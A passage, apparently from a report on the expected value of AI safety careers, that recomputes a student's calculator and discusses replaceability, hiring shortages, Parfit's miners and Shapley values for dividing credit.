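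With a baseline risk of 10% and 1,100 people in the field, one more person averts between 1.3 and 130 microdooms if AI safety falls between these limits. The lower limit holds only if safety is solvable in principle. If no method can make a superintelligent AI safe, additional researchers could still help by showing this early enough for governments to stop its development, but a model of how quickly researchers solve problems doesn't measure that contribution.

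## A student's 2026 calculator for an AI safety career

In April 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania applied the doubling formula to a real choice between doing AI safety research and starting companies to donate the profits. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), published on the EA Forum, presents the calculation with a spreadsheet in which readers could change every input.

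Hazem wanted to convince college friends who doubted that AI was dangerous, so he tried to keep every assumption modest. Even so, he estimated that a person would have to donate $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as one inexperienced safety researcher.

### The inputs

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.75% |
| Fraction of the risk removed by each doubling of total research | 5% |
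| The student's own research, adjusted for quality | 1.7 years |
| All safety research by everyone | about 15,000 years |
| Share of the student's work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life by donation | $4,000 |

The 1.7-year figure is based on a very short career. Hazem expected to graduate in May 2029 and assumed that safety work would stop mattering once someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the calculator, AGI arrives around 2033, which leaves 3.6 working years.

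It also counted a beginner's years at less than full value. At Norwegian universities, the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. Hazem therefore used a multiplier of 0.3 for the first two years, then 0.7 for the next two, which gives 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.7.

The total of 15,000 person-years fits the earlier estimate of about 6,000 by late 2025, if the field grows by 21% a year until mid-2030. By early 2033 the total would be about 24,000, and using that figure would cut the result by more than a third.

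Hazem called the 30% a judgement call and offered as evidence only that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew 1.25-fold. If anything, this seems to point the other way, because when applicants multiply faster than jobs, somebody else would more likely have taken any particular job.

The 90 billion people include future generations. Hazem assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, so the expected number of future births is 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02, or 165 billion. Hazem halved this because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, then added the 8 billion people now alive to get about 90 billion.

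The 2% is pessimistic, as Hazem intended. It amounts to almost 8% per century, whereas the experts Hazem cites put the risk from causes other than AI at roughly 3%. With their figure, about 225 billion people would be at stake.

### A total twice as large as the inputs give

Each doubling removes 5% of the risk, and log₂(1 ÷ 0.95) is 0.074, so the individual risk reduction is:

0.0075 × 0.074 × (1.7 ÷ 15,000) × 0.3 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁸

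This is about 2 in 100 million, or a fifth of the effect of the career in the first example. Multiplying it by 90 billion people gives about 1,700 lives saved. Saving that many lives at $4,000 each would cost $6.8 million. Hazem reported $13.6 million, exactly twice as much.

The adjustment for short timelines doesn't explain the gap, because Hazem applied it afterwards. Matching the $13.6 million with a donation in the middle of the career would take $18.4 million, because the calculator counts a dollar donated then as only 74 cents. Dividing $18.4 million by 3.6 years gives the $5.1 million a year.

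Either of two mistakes would roughly explain the difference. If the spreadsheet used a 10% reduction per doubling instead of 5%, the total would be about $14 million. If it left out the halving for catastrophes that aren't permanent, the total would be about $13 million. The spreadsheet may instead have used 7%, the figure Hazem gave in a comment under the post, but that would raise the total only to $9.6 million.

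Another published result doesn't fit a 5% reduction per doubling either. According to Hazem, lowering the reduction to 3% cuts the matching donation to $1 million a year, but going from 5% to 3% should only cut it from $5.1 million to about $3 million. The published figure is about right if the reduction started at 7% and the baseline risk was also cut to 0.38%, so Hazem may have taken the results from different versions of the spreadsheet.

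With the published inputs, the matching donation is about $2.5 million a year. That is still far more than almost anyone can give, so the mistake doesn't change the student's decision. But it shows that a twofold error is hard to notice when there is nothing to compare the number with.

### Discounting health donations for short timelines

Hazem argued that saving a child from malaria does less good if AGI is coming soon, and divided the future into three cases:

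- There is a 28.5% chance that AGI arrives and goes well. AI then ends extreme poverty within a few years, so the child would have survived anyway, and the donation keeps perhaps 10% of its value.
- There is a 0.2% chance of AI catastrophe. The child lives about two more years instead of 58, so the donation keeps about 3% of its value.
- There is a 71.3% chance that AGI hasn't arrived, and the donation keeps its full value.

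The weighted average is 74%, which raises the effective cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400. Hazem didn't discount the safety career in the same way, because preventing a catastrophe is worth the same no matter when AGI arrives.

Almost all of the discount comes from the first case, where the reasoning is doubtful. A technology that arrives in 2033 can't save a child who would die of malaria in 2031. If AGI arrived before the donor gave, the donor would presumably notice and use the money for something else. The argument works better for programmes whose benefits come much later, such as higher earnings in adulthood. If AGI also helped people live longer, saving a child just before it arrived would be worth more than 58 years of life.

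Without the discount in the first case, a donation keeps 99.8% of its value. The second case is much sounder but has little effect when the chance of catastrophe is so low. It would matter a great deal to someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone within five years, since saving a small child would then be worth only a little over half as much as usual.

### Who counts, and where the money could go

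More than 90% of the people at stake in the calculator haven't been born. If we count only the 8 billion alive today, the career saves about 150 lives, worth $600,000 at $4,000 each. The donor in the earlier example, who gave $20,000 a year for forty years, saved almost as many.

Michael Dickens, a commenter on the post, liked that it gives some weight to future people without arriving at astronomical numbers, though he wasn't sure the method was right. It is certainly more restrained than Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives. But Hazem compared the career with GiveWell donations to persuade people who cared about global poverty and doubted the risk from AI. Many of them would think it a big assumption that 82 billion hypothetical people matter as much as living children.

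The annual figure also looks high because the calculator divides the total by only 3.6 years. It gives a 71% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the middle of that period. If AGI takes decades, the donor can keep giving and the researcher can keep working. This matters particularly for someone who wants to start companies, since founders rarely have millions to give away within four years of graduating.

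Several commenters asked why Hazem compared the career with donations to health charities rather than to AI safety. Hazem replied that readers who doubted the importance of AI risk would find a comparison with AI safety donations circular. But a donor who accepts the calculator's inputs wouldn't give to health charities.

That donor could match the career surprisingly easily. After the 30% adjustment, the student's 1.7 years come to only about half a year of research that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Paying for one additional researcher of average ability for six months would achieve as much. If a year of such a researcher's work cost $200,000 (an invented figure), a gift of about $100,000 would match the whole career.

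This assumes that the money creates an additional job and that a suitable person is available to fill it. If only 30% of the donation made a difference, the donor would have to pay for 1.7 years, or $340,000. Either amount is tiny compared with $18.4 million. So the calculator doesn't show that an entrepreneur who expects to donate even moderately large sums should become a researcher.

The next table changes one input at a time, using the recomputed total and leaving out the discount on donations.

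| Change to the inputs | Expected lives saved | Donation that saves as many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700 | $6.8 million |
| Baseline risk of 0.38% | 860 | $3.4 million |
| Baseline risk of 25% | 57,000 | $226 million |
| 1% reduction per doubling | 330 | $1.3 million |
| 10% reduction per doubling | 3,500 | $14 million |
| Two-year career | 600 | $2.4 million |
| 3% of the work wouldn't otherwise happen | 170 | $680,000 |
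| Only the 8 billion people now alive | 150 | $600,000 |

Hazem wrote that rejecting the career would require several of these sceptical beliefs at once, and that holding so many was overconfident. But moderate doubts can be enough, because their effects multiply. Suppose we count only people now alive and use a baseline risk of 0.38%, a reduction of 3% per doubling and a 10% chance that nobody else would have done the work. The career then saves 15 lives. Saving that many through donations would cost $60,000, or about $17,000 a year for 3.6 years, which many well-paid graduates could give.

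None of those inputs is extreme. Hazem takes a reduction below 3% to mean that the whole field is nearly useless, but 3% is the effect of a single doubling of research. Going from 15 to 15,000 years of research takes about ten doublings, which together would remove 26% of the risk.

Hazem's point about overconfidence is still partly right, because an expected value averages over everything that might be true. A sceptic who gives the published inputs a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise thinks the work is worthless, should still expect it to save 170 lives. To justify the figure of 15 lives, someone would have to be fairly sure that the optimistic inputs are wrong, not just believe that the pessimistic ones are the most likely.

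### The forecast that Samotsvety never made

Hazem attributed the baseline risk of 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. In May 2026, a member of the group commented that the group had never given this figure. Its published estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and even the most optimistic individual forecast was higher than 0.75%.

Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the result by 33. Hazem's reported total rises from $13.6 million to $453 million, and the recomputed total rises from $6.8 million to $226 million. If only people now alive are counted, the career saves about 5,000 lives instead of 150.

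Hazem no longer knew where the 0.75% had come from, and suspected they hadn't checked it while using Anthropic's AI model Claude to find sources. They left the post as it was, with a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought this was reasonable, since most of the other inputs looked about right and the correct forecast made the case for safety work stronger.

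The 0.75% works as a sceptic's assumption, whoever it came from. In a forecasting tournament that Hazem cites, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. But a reader who saw a respected group's name beside the 0.75% would have given it more weight than a number the student had made up.

The same member found a second error, in the date of AGI. Hazem had cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 that doesn't exist. The real one dates from January 2023, and the member considered it out of date.

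This error could lower the estimate. If AGI arrives two years after the student graduates, they will have done only 0.6 quality-adjusted years of research, about a third of the original figure. If it arrives before May 2029, they will have done none. People who think catastrophe is likely often expect AGI soon, so raising the risk to 25% without shortening the 3.6-year career may overstate the student's impact.

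With the later date of about 2040 that Hazem attributes to the superforecasters, the student's contribution would rise to roughly 7.5 quality-adjusted years. But the rest of the field would also have done far more research by then. If it kept growing by 21% a year, the student's share of the total would be slightly smaller than in the original calculation.

### Lower-bound reasoning

Hazem's use of modest inputs comes from *Doing Good Better*, a 2015 book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who calls the method "lower-bound reasoning". Someone comparing two careers uses a cautious value for every uncertain input of the first. If the first career still looks better, they can choose it without knowing how good it really is.

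MacAskill applied a calculation of this kind to an Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) who was considering politics as a career. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reports in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of the book, that he put such a student's odds of becoming an MP at one in thirty. Using conservative estimates of the resources an MP controls, he valued the attempt at £8 million, enough to justify it.

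MacAskill's careers organisation published a similar calculation in more detail. 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* begins with the UK government's budget of £720 billion in 2013. It gives PPE graduates a sixth of the influence that MPs and ministers have, and gives one capable and ambitious graduate a fiftieth of that. MPs and ministers get an eighth of the influence over policy, and policy determines half of how the government spends its money:

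£720 billion × 1/6 × 1/50 × 1/8 × 1/2 = £150 million

A politician has to bargain with colleagues and can't direct money as freely as a donor. 80,000 Hours therefore divided the result by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on how unusual the politician's aims are, and got £7.5 million to £75 million. MacAskill's £8 million is near the bottom of that range.

Some of these inputs are based on data. For example, people who studied PPE at Oxford made up about 5% of MPs and 20% to 25% of cabinet ministers. But the one-eighth figure is a guess that 80,000 Hours got by halving three times, to account for the influence of voters, of officials and regulators, and of others in party politics.

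The method is sound if every input is a lower bound and the formula includes everything that matters. The result can even be a safer lower bound than any single input. Suppose a formula multiplies five positive inputs with independent errors of similar size, and each chosen value has a 90% chance of being too low. The product then has only about a one in 500 chance of being too high, because the inputs that are too low usually outweigh any that are too high.

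In practice, the inputs are often just numbers that sound cautious. 80,000 Hours described its estimates as conservative throughout, but also expected them to "decrease rather than increase with further inquiry". Further inquiry should usually raise a lower bound, so these estimates were closer to best guesses that 80,000 Hours suspected were too optimistic.

The 5% reduction per doubling is a similar case. It is the lower end of a range that a commenter suggested in 2022, and nobody has shown that the true figure is unlikely to be lower. Hazem conceded that it would be near zero if present research turned out to be useless for future AI systems. Commenters who worried about harmful safety work pointed out that it could also be negative, so it has no positive lower bound.

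The claim is easier to defend as a claim about expected value. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a 5% reduction per doubling, and an 80% chance of no reduction, can use the average of 1%, and the career is still worth $1.3 million in the table. But that average is a best guess about the effect of research, so the calculation no longer relies only on modest inputs.

A cautious comparison should also estimate the alternative generously, because a low estimate for an AI safety career doesn't prove much if the estimate for the alternative is low too. Hazem's calculator reduces the value of health donations by 26% and counts future generations only for AI safety, although children saved from malaria may have descendants too. It also leaves out donations to AI safety, which may well be the student's best alternative.

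In 2011, Karnofsky objected to adjustments that look cautious but leave a rough estimate enormous. Srinivasan made the related complaint about MacAskill's book that the more uncertain the figures are, the less the calculation adds to common sense. She also thought such models could easily produce "exactly what we want to hear". Her example was the technology workers who had concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was the most important cause.

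This objection is stronger against the AI calculator than against the political one, because historical records at least show how many PPE graduates became MPs. But common sense doesn't settle the student's choice either. It suggests that safety research and donating a fortune are both admirable, but not how large the fortune would have to be for donating to be the better choice.

### A lower estimate from the same month

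In April 2026, another writer published a rougher calculation of how much good each hour of safety work does, counting years of life instead of lives. It shows how far apart two cautious estimates can be.

The low estimate gives each of the 8.3 billion people now alive another 40 years, for a total of 332 billion years. If extinction comes in 30 years, they lose only the last quarter of this, or 83 billion years. The writer gave the whole field a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point over 20 years, with 10,000 researchers sharing the credit:

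83 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 20 = about 40 years of life per year of work

This is about one life saved per year of work. By the writer's figures, donating £3,000 a year to charity saves 1.2 lives, so the donor does slightly more good than the researcher.

In the median estimate, extinction comes in ten years and would cost 500 billion years of life. This allows for rising life expectancy and for people born in the meantime. The field has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points, and 2,500 researchers share the credit over five years:

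500 billion × 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 2,500 ÷ 5 = 1 million years of life per year of work

If 40 years of life count as one life, a researcher saves one life for every five minutes of work. A donor would have to give £62.5 million a year to match this. The student also began a high estimate, in which people live until the heat death of the universe, but abandoned it because the numbers were too large for the calculator.

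The median estimate is about 24,000 times the low estimate. A factor of 1,000 comes from the individual risk reduction, which is one in 100,000 in the median case and one in 100 million in the low case. Another factor of six comes from the larger number of life-years at stake, and a factor of four comes from the shorter period of work.

Hazem's inputs fall between the two. If we count only people now alive and assume each has 40 years left, they give about 1,700 years of life per year of work, roughly 40 times the low estimate, although both were deliberately pessimistic. The low estimate is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out everyone born during the 30 years before the catastrophe.

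Even the low estimate is generous in other respects. Neither version includes a baseline risk, so the one or five points must be percentage points subtracted from the total risk. If the writer meant a 5% reduction in an existing 10% risk, the median falls to 100,000 years of life per year of work.

Both versions also divide the field's effect equally among its researchers, which gives the average contribution rather than what one more person would add. A commenter suspected that many safety researchers work only on making products safer, and the writer suggested adjusting the number of people if only 200 of about 2,000 do anything useful. That would raise the average for those 200 tenfold, but a newcomer who doesn't know which group they will join has a one-in-ten chance of being among them, so their expected impact stays the same.

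The writer did not account for work that someone else would have done. Applying Hazem's 30% lowers the median to 300,000 years of life per year of work. If returns are also logarithmic, one more person adds about an eighth of the average, or about 38,000 years of life, equivalent to donating £2.4 million a year. The same two corrections reduce the low estimate from 40 years of life to about 1.4, equivalent to donating £85 a year.

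## Jobs that someone else would fill, and results that many people share

The 30% in Hazem's calculator is a guess at how much of a safety researcher's work nobody else would have done. Effective altruists learned to ask this question about doctors. In *Replaceability*, the blogger jefftk (2012) imagined a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70. She saves about 4,000 lives, and a donor at the time would have had to give $200,000 a year for forty years to match her. But if she retires at 47, the 2,000 people she would have gone on to save don't die. Other surgeons operate on them, and her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital hires a replacement.

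### How many lives one more doctor saves

Gregory Lewis applied to medical school at 17, hoping to make a difference. After qualifying in Britain, he tried to calculate how large that difference was in *How many lives does a doctor save?* (Lewis, 2015). He measured health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life that people lose to illness and early death, and treated 30 DALYs as one life.

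Dividing the benefits of British medicine among British doctors gives about 2,100 DALYs each, or 70 lives per career. That is an average. To find what one more doctor adds, Lewis compared countries with many doctors and countries with few. The latest version of his estimate, in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, uses this curve:

DALYs per 100,000 people = 500,000 ÷ (8.96 + doctors per 100,000 people) + 25,060

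(The published formula has 50,000 instead of 500,000, but 50,000 doesn't give his results.) Britain has about 300 doctors per 100,000 people. A 301st doctor lowers the yearly loss from 26,678 DALYs to 26,673. Five DALYs a year for forty years is 200, or about seven lives.

Lewis then made further corrections, each of which lowered the number again:

| Estimate | Lives saved per career |
|---|---|
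| Average over all British doctors | 70 |
| One more doctor, from the curve | 7 |
| Allowing for wealth, education and other causes of good health | 3 |
| Allowing for the work of nurses and other staff | 1.7 or fewer |
| Allowing for the fixed number of places at medical school | 0.8 or fewer |

Lewis concluded "one or two", slightly more than his corrections give. Even the 3 is uncertain, because the link between doctors and health was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for the other causes.

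In his first year as a doctor, Lewis also gave away about £10,000, half of it to global health charities. At $5,000 per life, that half saved 1.6 lives, perhaps as many as he would save in his whole medical career. Comparisons like this made earning to give popular, because few others in the same well-paid job would donate as much of their salary.

Most of the fall from 70 lives to one comes from diminishing returns, which lower the estimate from 70 to 7. The career models of 2022 and 2023 also tried to allow for diminishing returns. Replacement comes in only at the last step, because another applicant would have taken Lewis's place if he hadn't gone to medical school. Diminishing returns determine how much the next person adds to a field, but someone who takes a job may not make the field any larger if another person would have filled it. The microdoom models assume that the field grows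 by one person.

### Where the runner-up goes

In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that people could estimate their impact in a job by subtracting what the next candidate would have done. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd came to think this was misleadingly simple, and in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he apologised to anyone the advice had discouraged from working at a good organisation.

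Todd pointed out that an employer that loses its preferred candidate may find nobody else suitable and leave the job empty. If it does hire someone else, that person may be considerably worse. The subtraction also ignores the runner-up, who is free to do something useful elsewhere if the preferred candidate takes the job.

The runner-up may in turn take a job that a third person would have had, and so on down a displacement chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nina takes a research job and does 10 units of good a year. Ben, the runner-up, would have done 8. He goes to another organisation and does 6, where Chloe would have done 5. Chloe takes a job that would otherwise have stayed empty and does 3. Nina's counterfactual impact is:

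(10 − 8) + (6 − 5) + 3 = 6

Nina seems to contribute 10, or 2 if we subtract only Ben's work. The answer of 6 depends heavily on the end of the chain. If there is no third job and Chloe becomes an ordinary software engineer, the total falls to 3. If everybody is equally good at each job, the differences in brackets are zero and Nina's impact equals the value of what the last person in the chain does. Nina should compare the total with what she would have achieved by doing something else, such as donating.

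In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd argued that the effects of replaceability partly cancel out. If other candidates are equally good, taking the job frees one of them for other work, and if not, the person who takes it is hard to replace. This is reassuring only if displaced candidates have other good jobs to go to. Todd noted that they can at least earn to give, though that may do far less good.

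The chain can also end up benefiting a different cause from the one the first person cares about. St Jules (2020) argues in *Replaceability with differing priorities* that someone who takes a job that would have been filled anyway may mostly advance the priorities of the people they displace. If Ben cares more about farm animals than about AI and goes to work for an animal charity, Nina's decision has helped animals more than she intended. Similarly, the $50 gift for vitamin A in effect paid for mosquito nets. Someone who earns to give has more control over which cause benefits.

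Looking only at the runner-up also makes small fields seem too attractive. In one simulation of 10,000 career choices, people chose between two fields with equally talented workers, but one field had ten times as many people and jobs as the other. The fields were about equally good choices, but people who subtracted only the runner-up's work picked the small field about three-quarters of the time, because the gap in talent between one person and the next is wider there. AI safety is a small field, so this bias may well affect people considering it.

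Todd guessed that competition for jobs typically halves a person's impact, and thought people should worry more about how good the organisation is and how well the job suits them. This seems about right for AI safety, because a factor of two or three is small compared with a thousandfold disagreement about how much one researcher lowers the risk. Competition matters more when someone is nearly indifferent between taking a job and donating, or when it reduces their impact by a factor closer to thirty.

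### Which people AI safety is short of

Whether a chain ends inside AI safety depends on whether employers can take on more people. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many employers couldn't hire more people even when they had the money. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality drops. Employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision, and rely on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had internal headcount limits.

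AI is making this harder for junior people. According to the interviews, experienced engineers notice when an AI agent writes badly designed code, while junior ones often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people who can choose research directions and manage AI systems.

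In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and came to a similar view. Training programmes produce plenty of young researchers, but the field lacks experienced people to lead them. Research managers are particularly scarce, though they needn't be great researchers. Heads of operations are also hard to find, and an organisation without one may be unable to grow. Jobs in operations and in building the field often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of this shortage to qualified people preferring to do research or policy work directly.

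These sources overlap more than they seem to, because Zurek relied heavily on material from MATS. Zurek had also been involved in AI safety for only four months. MATS chose whom to interview, describes its findings as impressions rather than measurements, and trains the people whom these employers hire. Both had little evidence about policy jobs, and Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. The shortage of senior researchers is still quite believable, since a field that has grown by about 21% a year will have many more newcomers than veterans.

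The implications for a junior applicant are less clear. Zurek also found that many of the fellowships that reject more than 97% of applicants take fewer people than they have room for. This suggests that, despite their high rejection rates, they accept everyone above some standard, in which case an applicant who clearly meets it takes nobody's place. But graduates then compete for the limited time of potential supervisors, and someone who gets a supervisor may push another graduate out of the field altogether, like Chloe in the version where there is no third job.

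A typical graduate of these programmes should probably count only a modest share of their work as additional, and Hazem's 30% may be reasonable or somewhat high. But if a research manager makes room for four juniors who would otherwise have left the field, the manager's counterfactual impact includes most of what all four achieve. A junior who would make a good manager in five years may do more good later than in their first job, and a calculation covering only a short career will mostly leave out that later impact.

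### What an employer would pay for a hire

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked organisations in effective altruism how much money would compensate them for losing a typical recent hire for three years. Many answered hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some answered millions. If these figures are right, most people should take a job at such an organisation rather than earn money to donate to it.

Critics asked why organisations that valued staff so highly hired so few and didn't raise salaries. One reply gave the example of an organisation with ten employees who cost $100,000 each and produce $1 million of value each, for a net gain of $9 million. If doubling everyone's pay attracts an eleventh, the organisation spends $2.2 million to produce $11 million, and the net gain falls to $8.8 million. Raising everyone's pay by 20% would be worthwhile if it attracted the same person, and the organisation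 would break even at a rise of about 80%. So a high value per hire should usually justify some increase in pay, but not always a large one.

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) largely gives up on the precise numbers. Mistakes had probably raised them, since most respondents had apparently thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. Keeping an employee also saves the cost of finding another, so a current employee is worth more than an equally good applicant. And an organisation that can easily raise money has little use for an extra donation, so it would want a great deal of money to make up for losing an employee of ordinary value. In that case, a donor should give to a different organisation.

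The same post shows why even small differences between candidates can matter. Suppose a new employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time each year. A candidate who produces $150,000 of value a year then adds a net $50,000, and one who produces $110,000 adds a net $10,000. The better candidate produces 36% more value but adds five times as much net value.

A later survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, tried to separate a person's value from their replaceability. It covered 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, who gave these average valuations:

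| What the organisation or movement gains | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Its first choice instead of its second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Its first choice instead of nobody | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A new member of the movement with the potential of a typical hire | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of an employee's value that the organisation would lose if it had to hire the runner-up. This is 33% for juniors and 31% for seniors, close to Hazem's guess. The median ratios that Rethink Priorities reports imply a share of 20% to 25%. These shares don't count the value of what the runner-up does next.

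The agreement with Hazem may be a coincidence. Individual answers to each question differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and several people found the questions too difficult. The organisers invited people largely for their knowledge of the movement's public image and funding, so the answers aren't specific to AI safety. The questions about hiring also didn't specify how long the employee would stay, which makes it hard to compare the amounts with an annual donation.

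Another critic pointed out that the third row is far too large compared with the first. At the published averages, a junior recruit would have to fill 23 junior jobs to be worth $2 million, and a senior recruit would have to fill 16 senior jobs, which would take 160 years at ten years per job. The reply was that the second row is the right comparison, and typical answers there differ by a factor of only about five. That is a better comparison, because a newcomer to the movement frees up the runner-up as well as doing a job. But it assumes that every job the newcomer takes would otherwise have stayed empty, so it probably still overstates the value of recruiting people compared with raising money.

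In AI safety, the exchange rate between people and money depends mainly on seniority. One grantmaker put the cost of funding an additional alignment researcher at about $100,000 a year. If a donation of that size does add a junior researcher, a junior who could donate $300,000 a year should do that instead of taking the job. But a researcher funded by donations also needs a supervisor, so the shortage of senior people lowers the value of both donations and junior applicants, and raises the value of anyone who can supervise. Grantmakers are also needed to give the money away. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, and some of them say they miss good opportunities for lack of time.

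### Parfit's trapped miners

The research manager and the four juniors can all claim the same results if the juniors couldn't work without a manager and the manager couldn't have produced those results alone. Derek Parfit showed in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing the credit, and letting each person choose the job that gives them the largest share, leads to bad choices.

Suppose a flood has trapped a hundred miners underground, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform, so the miners will survive either way, but the ten will die if you join. Dividing the credit equally would still lead you to join, because it gives you 25 lives for joining and ten for leaving.

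In another version, there is no fifth person, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is still 25, so if you go by shares, you now leave, and 50 people live while 100 die. Parfit's solution in both cases is to compare what happens if you join with what happens if you don't. In the first version, 100 people survive if you join and 110 if you leave. In the second, 100 survive if you join and 50 if you leave.

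Lewis's correction for nurses faces the same objection if it is meant to divide credit between doctors and nurses. If an operation needs both a surgeon and a nurse, it can't happen at all without the surgeon. The correction makes more sense as a statistical adjustment, because countries with more doctors usually have more nurses too, so the curve for doctors also includes the effect of nurses.

### Two donors and twice the credit

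Counterfactual impact has its own oddity, because different people's impacts can't be added together. In the version without a fifth rescuer, each of the four counts as saving all hundred miners, which adds up to 400 even though there are only a hundred. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses an example with two donors to argue that this can also lead to bad choices.

Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, or none if it gets only half the money. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P would fail without either of them. Their impacts sum to 30, twice the good they do. If Alice gives to Q and Bob to R, each has an impact of only 10, but together they do 20 units of good. So donors who try to maximize their own counterfactual impact may prefer the worse outcome.

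The possible totals are:

| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

The table shows that counterfactual reasoning leads Alice to her best choice, given what Bob does. If Bob is certain to fund P, she should fund it too. If he is certain to fund R, she should fund Q. But they can get stuck in the top left corner, where neither can improve the result by switching alone. To do better, they would have to talk to each other and switch together.

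### Shapley values

Sempere recommends a different measure, the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced for games in which players cooperate. A person's Shapley value is the amount the total rises when that person joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time.

For project P there are two orders. If Alice joins first, she adds nothing and Bob adds 15. If Bob joins first, he adds nothing and Alice adds 15. Alice's Shapley value is therefore:

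(0 + 15) ÷ 2 = 7.5

Bob's Shapley value is also 7.5, and the two values add up to 15. With Q and R, each donor adds 10 whether counted first or second, so each has a Shapley value of 10. Donors who want the highest Shapley value therefore prefer Q and R, which is the better plan.

For n participants, where v(S) is the good that a group S would do by itself, the Shapley value of participant i is:

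φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of people in it. The fraction is the proportion of possible joining orders that have exactly the members of S before i.

Shapley values always sum to the total impact, and people who contribute in the same way get equal shares. They also handle cases in which counterfactual impacts sum to less than the total. For example, Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither made a counterfactual difference to whether it existed, but each gets half the credit under Shapley values.

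A hiring round has the same structure. Suppose seven equally good applicants, with nothing else to do, apply for a job that produces 100 units of good. Each applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero. An applicant adds something to the total only if the employer joins first and that applicant second, which happens in one order out of 56, so each has a Shapley value of 100 ÷ 56, or about 1.8. The employer gets the remaining 87.5. (Sempere gives 2.4 and 85.7, which are the values for six applicants.)

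This seems a sensible way to divide praise, but an applicant who has other useful work to do should still leave the job to another applicant.

### Which measure to use

People who choose by Shapley value can make as bad a mistake as the rescuers who divided up the miners. Suppose a donor with $5,000 can either save one person whom nobody else will help, or fund a project that saves three people and that another donor is 99.9% certain to fund anyway. Either donor could save the three alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5 lives for that project. The donor with the $5,000 would therefore choose the project, which saves 0.003 additional lives in expectation, instead of saving the one person.

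Defenders of Shapley values reply that this misapplies the method, and that one should treat the other donor's decision as fixed once it is settled. That gives the right answer, but only because the calculation then becomes the same as the counterfactual one. Others argue that large funders' decisions are rarely settled, because the funders adjust to each other's spending year after year. This is a good reason to predict how other funders will react, but a careful counterfactual estimate should do that anyway.

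Shapley values also depend on how one counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state runs a vaccination programme, and a charity's reminders persuade another 500,000 people to come. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the value is about 45,000. How the government is divided into agencies shouldn't affect the charity's decision to send reminders.

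A person choosing a career should therefore use counterfactual impact, including what the runner-up does next. People who can plan together, like Alice and Bob, should compare the total impact of each joint plan. Shapley values are useful afterwards, for dividing credit or checking whether several organisations have claimed the same result.

That check matters in AI safety, where many people can claim credit for the same researcher's work. Suppose the career from the beginning of this report, which saves 800 lives, needed a donor, a training programme, an employer and the researcher, and would have failed without any one of them. Each can truthfully claim all 800 lives, which are worth $4.4 million in GiveWell-equivalent dollars. If each is willing to spend that much, the four could spend $17.6 million in money and forgone earnings on a result worth $4.4 million. Each has a Shapley value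 of 200 lives, worth $1.1 million, and if none of them spends more than that, the total stays within $4.4 million. They could also add up their costs before they start and compare the total with the value of the result.

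## 80,000 Hours' ranking of AI against other causes

Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety needs to compare the impact they would have there with the impact they could have on other problems, such as malaria, factory farming or pandemics. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked such problems since 2014 and has put AI first since 2016.

### The three ratios

The method in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies a problem's scale, its solvability (another word for tractability) and its neglectedness. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the method, writes them out as ratios:

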